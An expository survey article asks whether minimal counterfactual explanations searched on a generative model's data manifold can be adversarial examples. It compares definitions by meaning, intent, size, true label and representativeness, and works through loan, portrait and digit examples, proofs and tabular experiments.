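# Can minimal on-manifold counterfactual explanations be adversarial examples?

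## Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and the data manifold

A counterfactual explanation explains the decision of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, by showing a slightly changed input that leads to a different decision. For a refused loan, this may be the same application with a higher income. For a portrait labeled "not blond", it may be the same face with lighter hair. An adversarial example also flips the decision, but nothing relevant to the input's true class has changed. For example, adding noise too faint to see to a photograph of a panda can make a classifier label it a gibbon. Computer scientists find both with the same kind of search. Many methods try to separate the two by allowing only realistic inputs, but researchers dispute how well this works, because a small, realistic change might still produce an adversarial example.

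The answer matters because people use such explanations to infer how a classifier works. If a slight change in the lighting on a cheek changes the label to "blond", a reader will conclude that the classifier relies on lighting. That conclusion is false if the label changed because of a quirk in how the classifier responds to that one photograph, and the reader can't detect the error from how realistic the picture looks.

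People do draw conclusions of this kind. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third also read counterfactuals, for instance that the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant. Averaged across nine such factors, the third group recommended acting on the factors more strongly than either of the other groups. The prediction alone made no significant difference to the advice. The experiment bears only indirectly on adversarial examples, because it measured beliefs about the world and not about the model, but it does show that readers infer much more from a counterfactual than that one changed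 input gets a different output.

European law gives such explanations some weight. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer had a right to an explanation, chiefly so that the customer could contest the decision. It added that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. Such information is close to a counterfactual explanation, and a misleading one would lead the customer to contest the decision on the wrong grounds.

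### The search for the nearest flip

A classifier takes a list of numbers, x, such as the entries of a loan application or the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes a score, f(x). With two classes, a positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is zero. The gradient of the score lists how fast the score rises as each input number increases while the others stay fixed, and it points in the direction in which the score increases fastest. To flip a decision, a program can compute the gradient, move the input a small step along it or against it, and repeat until the input crosses the boundary.

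Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, turned this into a method of explanation. Their standard example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan with £45,000. To find such a statement they hold the classifier fixed and look for the input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original application, y′ is the score the applicant needs, d measures distance and λ is a weight. The first term, the classification loss, shrinks as the score approaches the target. The second term keeps the new application close to the original. An income of £38,000 would leave the first term too large, and £90,000 would change the application more than the decision requires. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the score is close enough to the target.

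Much depends on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features, after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how widely it varies in the data:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This distance favours solutions that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to communicate. When they used plain squared differences instead on records of law students, their search proposed a grade-point average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7, and −1.6 for one who had 3.7. The classifier can take these values as input, but no student could have them.

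### Adversarial examples from the same search

Four years earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had found the first adversarial examples for deep image classifiers by minimising c|r| + loss(x + r, l), where r is the change to the image x, l is the intended wrong label and c is a weight. This objective is also a distance plus a classification loss. Wachter and colleagues noticed the similarity and called the smallest change that alters an image's classification "a counterfactual by a different name".

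The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A network called GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss J with respect to every pixel, kept only its sign, and shifted each pixel by a tiny amount ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

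With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, GoogLeNet classified the altered photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although it looked unchanged to the human eye. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as many small changes adding up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. Shifting each input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by εmn. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel shifts by more than ε.

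The same work made adversarial training a practical defence. In this method, the network learns from both the original training images and perturbed copies, all with the correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two sets equal weight. On handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced one network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Researchers call a classifier robust if its output changes little under small perturbations. The drawback of adversarial training as a remedy for misleading explanations is that it produces a different classifier. If a bank must explain why it refused an application last month, it has to explain the model it used then.

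Wachter and colleagues therefore looked for other differences between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. They observed that standard attacks use distances that favour small changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change few. They also suggested, informally, that adversarial images lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", so a counterfactual must come from a possible world as well as a close one. They left characterising that space to further research.

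### The data manifold and its approximations

Picking the brightness of every pixel at random would practically never produce a natural image. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses this thought experiment to explain why researchers picture realistic inputs as a thin surface, the data manifold, inside the much larger space of possible inputs. The manifold is like a sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room, where two coordinates locate any point on the sheet and almost any step in a random direction leaves it. Real images also resemble a smooth surface because one can always deform a picture slightly and still have a picture. Estimates for common image datasets put the manifold's dimension orders of magnitude below the number of pixels.

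Nobody has a formula for this surface, so researchers approximate it with a generative model, which learns from real data to produce similar data. In the simplest case, the model has a latent space with a compact set of coordinates z, and a generator g that turns each z into an image g(z). The approximate manifold is the set of all images g can produce.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder compresses an image into latent coordinates, with a little noise added, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training also keeps the coordinates close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so points between those of real images tend to decode into plausible images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A GAN has no built-in encoder, so editing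 a given photograph requires first searching for a z that reproduces it, and the match may be imperfect.

Diffusion models offer another way to pull an altered photograph back towards realistic images. During training, noise is gradually added to images, and a network learns to remove it step by step. The method adds some noise to the altered photograph, then uses the network to remove it. The basic version works directly on pixels, with no compact latent space, but *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions* (2024) notes that such models efficiently learn distributions that occupy only a low-dimensional manifold.

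These approximations differ in quality. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues find that diffusion models and some GANs can learn a low-dimensional manifold, but that other types, including VAEs and normalizing flows (invertible generative models), fail to account for it properly. In practice, therefore, calling a point "on the manifold" means that the particular generative model being used can generate it.

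### The constrained search and the hope behind it

With a manifold M in hand, the search acquires a second condition. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write it as follows, for an original x with a positive score:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0 and x′ ∈ M

Ideally, d measures distance along the manifold. A handwritten digit and a slightly rotated copy differ in many pixels but are close together on the manifold of realistic digits.

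Programs usually handle the second condition by searching in latent space. In the version that Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, give, the search minimises

loss(f(g(z′)), y′) + λ d(g(z), g(z′))

where z is the latent code of the original image and λ now weights the distance. The program takes gradient steps in z′ and lets the generator turn the result into an image. By the chain rule, the gradient in latent space is the pixel gradient multiplied by a matrix that records how each pixel responds to each latent coordinate. Whatever part of the pixel gradient the generator cannot produce drops out in the multiplication, and the noise on the panda should drop out with it. Bender and colleagues get a similar effect from a diffusion model by passing the gradient back through the denoising steps.

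*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest account of why restricting the search to the manifold ought to exclude adversarial examples. The classifier's gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary. Because the manifold has far fewer dimensions than pixel space, the gradient is very probably perpendicular to the manifold too, so a search in pixel space leaves the realistic images almost at once. In one example, a classifier labels a celebrity portrait "not blond". A pixel-space search raises the classifier's confidence in "blond" to about 99% by adding what looks like unstructured noise. A search in the latent space of a normalizing flow reaches the same confidence by changing the face in ways a viewer can recognise. Distances in pixel space did not separate the adversarial examples from the counterfactuals, but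 the adversarial examples had larger distances in latent space, which Dombrowski and colleagues interpret as confirmation that they lie off the manifold.

Other papers also distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples by whether they lie on the data manifold. *Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation* (2021) describes all counterfactuals as in-distribution, meaning typical of the data, and most adversarial examples as out-of-distribution. A review, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), shows two paths across the decision boundary, a short one that leaves the manifold and a slightly longer one that follows it, and recommends a penalty that steers the search towards the longer path. In 2025, Cao and colleagues called generative models the standard way to avoid adversarial artefacts.

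Dombrowski and colleagues found their adversarial examples with a search that was free to leave the manifold, and it did. That is good evidence about where an unconstrained search ends up, but much weaker evidence that the manifold contains no adversarial examples. Restricting the search to the manifold removes every candidate off it, but minimisation still picks the nearest remaining candidate that flips the decision, whatever caused the flip. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) points out that some attacks even confine their own search to the data manifold. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, cite several studies that found adversarial examples there.

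A milder failure can occur even where the boundary is smooth. Cao and colleagues note that a latent search typically stops just after it crosses the classifier's learned boundary, which may differ from the boundary between the true classes. The search can then produce a digit that the classifier labels a 6 even though it lacks key features of a 6.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

Bender and colleagues trace the risk of on-manifold adversarial examples to "spurious local variations", small-scale changes in a classifier's output that do not represent how the output varies more broadly. Suppose a classifier labels a certain portrait "blond" once the hair is 7 units lighter on some scale. The classifier ignores cheek shading almost everywhere, but for this portrait the decision also flips when one cheek is between 2.0 and 2.1 units darker, and only in that range. All these pictures are realistic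 faces. The minimal search returns the one with the darker cheek because it requires the smaller change, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the classifier generally relies on cheek shading.

A model may have a different fault if it relies broadly on a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the class in the training data without determining it. In an illustration by Bender and colleagues, a classifier changes its decision from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair darkens, but also when the person gains a beard. Beards do not determine hair colour, but if the classifier has learned to rely on them, adding one will flip its decision on many portraits. A counterfactual that adds a beard then accurately explains how a badly trained model decides. Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" classifiers, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioners.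 Bender and colleagues want explanations to expose this kind of flaw, and they consider that more important than image quality.

Thus only the flip through the beard, not the one through the cheek, is a genuine change, because it works through a feature the model relies on broadly, whether or not it should. Neither flip changes anyone's hair colour, so the true label cannot distinguish them, and scholars disagree about whether "adversarial" should cover both.

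## Conceptual analyses of what makes a counterfactual adversarial

Wachter and colleagues suggested that an adversarial example, unlike a counterfactual explanation, either comes from a badly chosen distance measure or lies outside the space of realistic inputs. Later authors have rejected both as definitions and instead define adversarial examples by the meaning of the changed features, the intention behind the search, the size of the change or the true label of the changed input. For realistic inputs, the true label gives the most precise definition, though not the most useful one for people who read explanations.

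### Meaning, intention and size

Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that neither of the original suggestions works. If adversarial examples failed to explain because the distance measure spreads the change over many pixels, an attack on very few pixels should yield an explanation. But changing a single pixel is usually enough to make an image classifier switch to at least one wrong class, and people learn little from being told that a picture was classified as a building because of how red one pixel is. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since they still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

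For Browne and Swift, whether a counterfactual explains a decision depends on whether the changed features mean anything to people. Income, grades and body-mass index are meaningful in this way but the brightness of a single pixel is not, so the same computation can explain a loan decision and produce nonsense for a photograph. A meaningful feature need not be a legitimate basis for the decision. A counterfactual that identifies race as the deciding factor in a hiring decision still explains the decision, even if the explanation mainly gives people a reason to disregard that decision. For images, Browne and Swift would like to search over meaningful features inside the network. An explanation might then state that the label would have been "car" instead of "building" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They concede that few neurons respond to only one kind of object,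 and researchers have found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) draws a similar distinction between the imperceptible noise of many attacks and the semantically meaningful changes of counterfactuals. The distinction works well for the panda example, but searching on the data manifold undermines it, because the generative model turns every candidate into something a person can describe, such as a darker cheek or a thicker pen stroke. A flip caused by darkening the cheek is semantically meaningful but still misleading.

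*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2021) raises a different objection to Browne and Swift. Researchers have built attacks on tabular data, where every column has a meaning, by changing features that experts consider irrelevant to the decision. Others have produced apparently sensible counterfactuals for images without first finding meaningful features inside the network. Meaningful features therefore help a reader understand a change, but they do not determine whether the change is adversarial.

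Some authors instead distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the purpose of the search. According to *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025), people craft adversarial examples to harm a model and counterfactual examples to understand it. Freiesleben accepts that the aims usually differ but denies that they can define either kind of example, because the same changed input can serve both aims. An applicant may want a counterfactual to deceive the bank, and an attacker may want a realistic input because it is harder to detect.

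The size of the change is a more practical criterion. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactuals while a classifier is still learning and reuses the unfinished ones for adversarial training, provided that no feature has changed by more than a small amount ε. This criterion is convenient for training but weak as a definition, because a counterfactual with a tiny change can also be a correct explanation. If a bank's classifier accepts everyone who earns at least £45,000, it is correct to tell a rejected applicant who earns £44,900 that another £100 would have been enough.

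### The true label

Freiesleben's own proposal starts from a thought experiment. Imagine an image classifier that is always right. Given a picture of a 3, a search can still find the nearest picture that the classifier labels a 9, and that picture will really show a 9. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing under different names. The difference, Freiesleben concludes, is that an adversarial example must receive a wrong label, whereas a counterfactual may receive a right or a wrong one. In symbols:

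x′ is a counterfactual to x if d(x, x′) is minimal subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

x′ is adversarial to x if d(x, x′) < ε, f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f(x′) ≠ y_true(x′)

Here f(x) is the predicted class and y_true(x′) is the true label of the changed input. The definitions also differ in that a counterfactual has to be the nearest input that changes the prediction, while an adversarial example only has to be near enough for the attacker's purposes. If a search for a counterfactual goes further than necessary and changes an applicant's gender as well as her salary, gender will look like a cause of the new decision even if the classifier ignores it. This doesn't matter to an attacker, and attacks that go well past the decision boundary often work on other models too. Freiesleben considers this difference less important than the true label. The definitions allow a single input to be both a counterfactual and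 an adversarial example.

In Freiesleben's loan example, a bank's classifier has learned from past customers that people with more pets repay more often. A refused applicant reapplies, claiming two more pets than she has, and the classifier approves the loan. Her ability to repay has not changed, so the second application is adversarial under the definition.

Freiesleben also disputes that such inputs must be unrealistic. Training examples from different classes lie far apart, so an image that is close to the original but gets another label was probably not in the training data. Many such images are realistic, and Freiesleben considers those the dangerous ones. A better distance measure may not exclude them. In the preprint of the same article, Freiesleben (2020) notes that the best-known adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any sensible measure would count them as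 close.

On the data manifold, the true label needs extra care. In pixel space, a small enough limit on the change keeps a picture looking the same, and its label with it. A small step along the manifold can turn a 5 into a 6, and a classifier that then answers "6" has made no mistake. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore build the condition into their definition. For an input x with label y, a changed version x̃ on the manifold is an on-manifold adversarial example if

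f(x̃) ≠ y but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

Here p(y | x̃) is the probability, under the true data distribution, that x̃ belongs to class y. So the classifier no longer predicts y, although y is still the most probable class. To enforce this condition, Stutz and colleagues train a separate generative model for each class. A generator trained only on 5s should produce only 5s, wherever the search moves in its latent space. They found such adversarial examples in several image datasets, and they regard them as ordinary generalisation errors, like the mistakes a classifier makes on new test images.

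That makes the definition very broad. In the earlier example, the classifier labels a digit a 6 before the loop of the 6 is closed. Most people would still call it a 5, and the definition counts it as adversarial. But the classifier may consistently rely on that loop and switch to "6" a little too early. Almost any imperfect classifier will produce cases like this near its boundary, and a counterfactual that displays one fairly represents how the model decides.

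The other difficulty is finding the true label. Freiesleben concedes in the preprint that true labels are often hard to obtain or unknown, and suggests using causal knowledge instead, so that an adversarial example would be a small change to a causally irrelevant feature that alters the prediction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) sorts counterfactuals for a smile classifier similarly. It calls a counterfactual false if the altered feature has no causal connection to smiling, but adds that such a counterfactual may reveal a shortcut the model has learned. "False" is an awkward term for this, because the explanation is correct and the problem is in the model.

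Browne and Swift argue that for loans, bail and hiring, no truth exists independent of the decision. This seems too strong for loans, since borrowers either repay or don't. But a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so in practice it can't check the true label of a counterfactual application either.

### Whether the change represents the model

Bender and colleagues use a criterion that does not involve the true label. They require a faithful counterfactual to make a change that is plausible in practice and that the classifier responds to strongly enough to flip its prediction. A minimal search can fail the second requirement by exploiting a spurious local variation. On this view, such a flip is adversarial whatever the true label is.

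One of their synthetic datasets shows how far this departs from the true-label definitions. Each image contains a small square on a plain background and is completely described by the square's brightness, the background's brightness, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The square's brightness is the relevant feature, but in the training images the background's brightness correlates with it. Because the background also covers far more pixels, the classifier learns to use the background.

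Suppose we change only the background of one of these images until the decision flips. The square is as bright as before, so the true label is the same and the new prediction is wrong. If the change counts as small, the image is an adversarial example by the definitions of Freiesleben and of Stutz and colleagues, but it is a genuine counterfactual by the criterion of Bender and colleagues, because the classifier responds to the background throughout the dataset. An explainer that discarded every flip with an unchanged true label would hide this model's main flaw from developers, who would badly want to see it.

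The conflict depends partly on what p stands for in the definition by Stutz and colleagues. Bender and colleagues also use a set of tissue images in which every malignant sample comes from one hospital and every benign sample from another. A malignant sample with the visual style of the second hospital never occurs in that data, so its probability is zero and p(y | x̃) is undefined. Calling such an image misclassified requires a wider distribution, in which either hospital can supply either kind of tissue. The choice of distribution also determines whether the image is on the manifold.

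The related requirement that counterfactuals be plausible can also hide the flaw. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it fits the real inputs of the target class, and faithful if it fits what the model has learned about that class. A realistic portrait of a brown-haired man does not resemble portraits of blond people, so it is implausible as a counterfactual for "blond", even if removing his beard is enough to make the classifier output "blond". An explainer that requires plausibility will then lighten the hair and leave the beard alone. Altmeyer and colleagues avoid this by placing the requirement on the model, aiming to train classifiers whose faithful counterfactuals are plausible.

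Bender and colleagues also set no threshold for how widely a model must rely on a feature for that reliance to count as representative. Suppose a classifier uses beards only when classifying men over sixty. This is much narrower than its reliance on hair colour, but much wider than a quirk in one photograph. Someone auditing decisions about older men would call the reliance representative, but someone describing the classifier as a whole might not. The criterion therefore needs a stated population and scale. In their experiments, Bender and colleagues approximate representativeness by checking whether a second model, trained to imitate the first, also changes its decision.

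### The four combinations

The true label may change or stay the same, and the model may rely on the changed feature broadly or only locally. The portrait that the classifier correctly labels "not blond" can illustrate all four combinations. As before, the classifier switches to "blond" once the hair is 7 units lighter, or when one cheek is between 2.0 and 2.1 units darker. Suppose that people would call the hair blond once it is at least 5 units lighter, and that a beard makes the classifier less likely to answer "blond".

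| Change to the portrait | True label | Reliance | Adversarial by the true label? | Adversarial by representativeness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair 7 units lighter | Changes | Broad | No | No |
| Beard removed | Stays | Broad | Yes | No |
| One cheek 2.05 units darker | Stays | Local | Yes | Yes |
| Hair 6 units lighter and one cheek 2.05 units darker | Changes | Local | No | Yes |

The criteria agree about the lighter hair and about the darker cheek on its own. The beard repeats the conflict over the background.

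The problem is easier to overlook in the portrait with both lighter hair and a darker cheek. Such a picture can arise when moving one coordinate in latent space changes several features together. A viewer who sees blond hair and the label "blond" naturally attributes the label to the hair. But lightening the hair by 6 units is not enough for this classifier, and if someone restores the original cheek, the label returns to "not blond". The apparent explanation is therefore wrong, even though the prediction is correct. Asking people whether the new picture shows a blond person would not reveal the problem, because they would correctly answer yes.

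All four cases assume the classifier was right about the original. Suppose instead that it labels a blond woman "not blond", and darkening her cheek by 2.05 units flips the decision. The new label is correct, so the altered picture is not adversarial under Freiesleben's definition or that of Stutz and colleagues, even though the same narrow quirk caused the flip. This situation is common in disputes, since people who demand an explanation often believe the original decision was wrong.

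The true label shows whether a model errs on the changed input, which someone defending it against attacks needs to know. For someone reading an explanation, representativeness is more useful because it distinguishes the background case from the cheek case and applies even when nobody knows the true label.

### Whether a local flip is a false explanation

One might object that a quirk is part of the model like everything else. The classifier would have output "blond" if the cheek had been 2.05 units darker, so the counterfactual is true. The definition by Wachter and colleagues supports this objection, because it requires only that the score would have been different if certain variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. They also stress that such statements describe what a decision-maker believes, which need not match reality. In their example, someone trusts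 a person for being a Capricorn, which is a silly reason but still the actual one.

The objection is correct about the single statement, but the general lesson readers draw from it can mislead them. Suppose a bank's classifier accepts everyone in an applicant's position who earns £45,000 or more, but because of a quirk it also accepts incomes between £38,000 and £38,100. The applicant earns £30,000 and asks for an explanation, and the minimal search returns £38,000. She would indeed have received the loan with that income, but she will wrongly assume that £39,000 would have been enough as well. If she were given the £45,000 counterfactual, she would be right to assume that a slightly higher income would also be enough. The two statements have the same form, so she cannot tell which kind she has been given. The bank could avoid misleading her by also stating the upper limit of £38,100, but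 that would reveal a defect in its model.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for, and it matters least to a person contesting one decision. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. When they allowed the race variable only its two valid values and searched for counterfactuals with an average predicted grade, the counterfactuals for Black students always changed their race to white. They argue that if a counterfactual found with a suitable distance changes someone's race, the treatment of that individual depends on race. This holds even if the dependence is local, because the complaint concerns one person. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

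The applicant with £30,000 could likewise complain that a bank that accepts £38,050 but refuses £39,000 is deciding arbitrarily. However, she would need to know about the refusal at £39,000, which she cannot learn from the counterfactual alone. A claim that the bank treats a whole group unfairly would need even more evidence. For systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues recommend large-scale statistical analysis rather than explanations of individual decisions.

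Developers debugging a model use counterfactuals to learn how it behaves in general. Freiesleben imagines a postal service whose counterfactuals suggest that its digit reader tells a 5 from a 6 by the line at the lower left. The postal service might conclude that the reader has already learned the digits well. This conclusion covers every envelope the reader will process, and it fails if the changes in classification came from quirks in a few images. A mistaken diagnosis also leads to the wrong repair. Someone who believes that a portrait classifier relies on cheek shading may collect photographs with more varied lighting, when the problem is that the classifier's output changes irregularly near individual portraits.

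Counterfactuals used as advice are the most exposed, because the person acts on them later and can rarely hit an exact target. Freiesleben points out that an applicant may need years to raise her salary, and by then she is older and the bank may be using another algorithm. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) keeps the main body of several classifiers fixed and varies only the last part, which draws the decision boundary. Accuracy stays largely the same, but counterfactual outcomes change. A bank could therefore update its model, notice no loss in quality, and still invalidate the advice it gave last year. An applicant who knows of a broad threshold at £45,000 can partly protect herself by aiming for £48,000, but if she was told £38,000, aiming a little higher would get her refused.

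## Mathematical arguments that a minimal search finds local variations

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* proves that some explanation methods compute exactly the same thing as known attacks. It covers several pairs of methods, including one pair that searches on the data manifold. The shared result could equally be a good explanation, so these proofs don't establish that the counterfactuals are adversarial examples. A more direct argument, based on the chain rule, is that confining a search to realistic inputs does not remove irregularities among those inputs.

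### The same step on a linear score

The simplest proof concerns a classifier whose score is linear, at least near the input: f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weights of the features. The method of Wachter and colleagues then looks for the change δ that minimises

(f(x + δ) − s)² + λ‖δ‖²

where s is the target score and ‖δ‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. Here λ weights the distance, not the classification loss, so letting λ shrink has the same effect as raising the weight in the original formula.

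Any part of δ perpendicular to w makes the change longer without affecting the score, so the best δ is a multiple of w, say a·w. Let m = s − f(x) be the gap that the score has to close. The objective becomes (a‖w‖² − m)² + λa²‖w‖², and setting its derivative to zero gives a = m/(λ + ‖w‖²). The change is therefore

δ = m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

If the target is the decision boundary, then s = 0 and m = −f(x). As λ goes to 0, the change becomes

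δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖²

The DeepFool attack repeatedly takes this step, moving an input to the nearest point on a linear approximation of the decision boundary.

Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and an applicant's score is −10. DeepFool changes the two features by 1.2 and 1.6, which brings the score to exactly 0. With λ = 1, the explanation method changes them by about 1.15 and 1.54, which brings the score to −0.38. The explanation method stops short of the boundary for every positive λ, so the two methods agree only in the limit. The 2021 preprint incorrectly gave a specific positive λ at which they coincide, because its derivation dropped a factor of 1/λ. The published version uses the limit instead.

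The equivalence depends on using Euclidean distance. On a linear score, minimizing the MAD-weighted distance that Wachter and colleagues preferred changes only the feature that moves the score most per unit of weighted distance. If both features in the example have the same MAD, this method raises the second by 2.5 and leaves the first unchanged. DeepFool makes a different change. The proof thus leaves out one of the differences that Wachter and colleagues noted between explanations and attacks.

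A linear score also has no local irregularities. It keeps changing at the same rate beyond the boundary, so an applicant who overshoots the counterfactual keeps the favourable decision. For such a classifier, one could equally say that DeepFool, an adversarial attack, produces good explanations.

### The same search in latent space

For realistic inputs, the relevant pair is a counterfactual method called C-CHVAE and an attack that produces "natural" adversarial examples. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, designed C-CHVAE for records such as credit applications. For an application x, it searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder with encoder E and decoder g. Users can protect features such as age, which then stay fixed. Without protected features, the method solves

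minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(g(E(x) + δ)) ≠ f(x)

where f now stands for the predicted class. The program draws random points from a thin shell around E(x), decodes them and checks the classifier's decision on each. If no decision flips, it moves on to the next larger shell. Otherwise it returns the flip closest to E(x).

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested C-CHVAE on data generated in three clusters, with a classifier that only checks whether the second feature exceeds 6. For points in one of the clusters, competing methods raised only that feature and produced counterfactuals in a corner with no data. Most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals lay inside the clusters. This is a benefit of the manifold constraint, but a classifier with a single threshold has no local irregularities, so the test cannot show whether the method avoids them.

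Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted attacks that look like ordinary data instead of noise. They trained a GAN together with an "inverter", which finds latent coordinates for a given input. Their attack returns g(z̃), where z̃ solves

minimise ‖z̃ − E(x)‖ subject to f(g(z̃)) ≠ f(x)

and E is the inverter. Substituting z̃ = E(x) + δ turns this into the problem that C-CHVAE solves. That substitution is the whole proof of Proposition 1 in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, which assumes that both methods use the same generator and encoder and that no features are protected. The search procedures are nearly identical too, since the attack also samples at growing distances and keeps the nearest flip.

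Because both searches are random, their outputs may still differ. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, and the searches succeed at latent distances r₁ and r₂, the two outputs are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart. This bound is weak because any two points at those latent distances satisfy it. For example, one output could change only the applicant's income and the other only their debts.

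### Experiments on tabular data

The same paper compares the methods on three datasets: Adult (predicting whether each of 48,842 people earns more than $50,000 a year), COMPAS (bail decisions for 10,000 defendants) and German Credit (1,000 loan applications). The researchers trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network on each dataset. They then flipped unfavourable decisions with each method and compared the changes to the features using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods rank the changes in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

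| Data and classifier | Wachter method and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and natural attack | C-CHVAE and DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

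Methods that search in the same space produce closely matching results, whether their designers meant them as explanations or as attacks. For example, C-CHVAE resembles the natural attack much more than it resembles DeepFool.

The near-perfect agreement between C-CHVAE and the natural attack is hardly surprising, because both methods used the same encoder and decoder and could change every feature. They were in effect almost the same program run twice with different random draws. A bank that kept the search from changing age would be solving a different problem from the attack. The experiments also did not test whether the changed applicants deserved the new decision, or whether a slightly larger change would have preserved it, so they cannot show which flips were adversarial, either by the true label or by representativeness.

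### What a shared objective leaves open

The formula of Zhao and colleagues does not include the true label either. They acknowledge an "implicit assumption" that small enough changes don't change the class, but some of their pictures cast doubt on it. One of their classifiers distinguished photographs of churches from those of towers with 71.3% accuracy. To change its prediction from "church" to "tower", the attack sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or replaced a tree with a tower. A photograph with a tower added may well belong in the tower class, in which case the classifier made no mistake.

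Their results on handwritten digits also support this. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) with 90.45% accuracy needed an average latent change of 1.24 before its prediction changed, while a neural network with 98.71% accuracy needed 1.61. In a small pilot study, 87% of the answers rated the digit that fooled the random forest as closer to the original than the one that fooled the network. As classifiers improve, the nearest image that changes the prediction gets further from the original. For a perfect classifier, that image would show a different digit, as in Freiesleben's thought experiment. The participants judged how natural the digits looked and how close they were to the original, but not which digit they showed, so the study can't tell us how many of these "adversarial examples" were misclassified.

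Zhao and colleagues also present their results as explanations. They note that dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 can make the network classify it as a 3, and they regard this as an insight into how the network decides. Pawelczyk and colleagues deny that counterfactuals fool a classifier "in a classical sense", because people must make a real effort to obtain the new decision. Neither description follows from the objective, which does not specify how the classifier's score behaves around the input. Whether the nearest flip is misleading depends on that behavior.

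### What the manifold constraint removes

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, work out which part of the classifier's gradient survives the manifold constraint. Let J be the generator's Jacobian, whose columns record how the image changes with each latent coordinate. Together, they span the directions in which one can move while staying on the manifold. For an image x = g(z), the chain rule gives

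∇_z f(g(z)) = Jᵀ ∇f(x)

Each entry on the left is the rate at which the score changes along one realistic direction. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, the update is z ← z + η∇_z f(g(z)), where η is the step size. To a first approximation, this changes the image by

η J Jᵀ ∇f(x)

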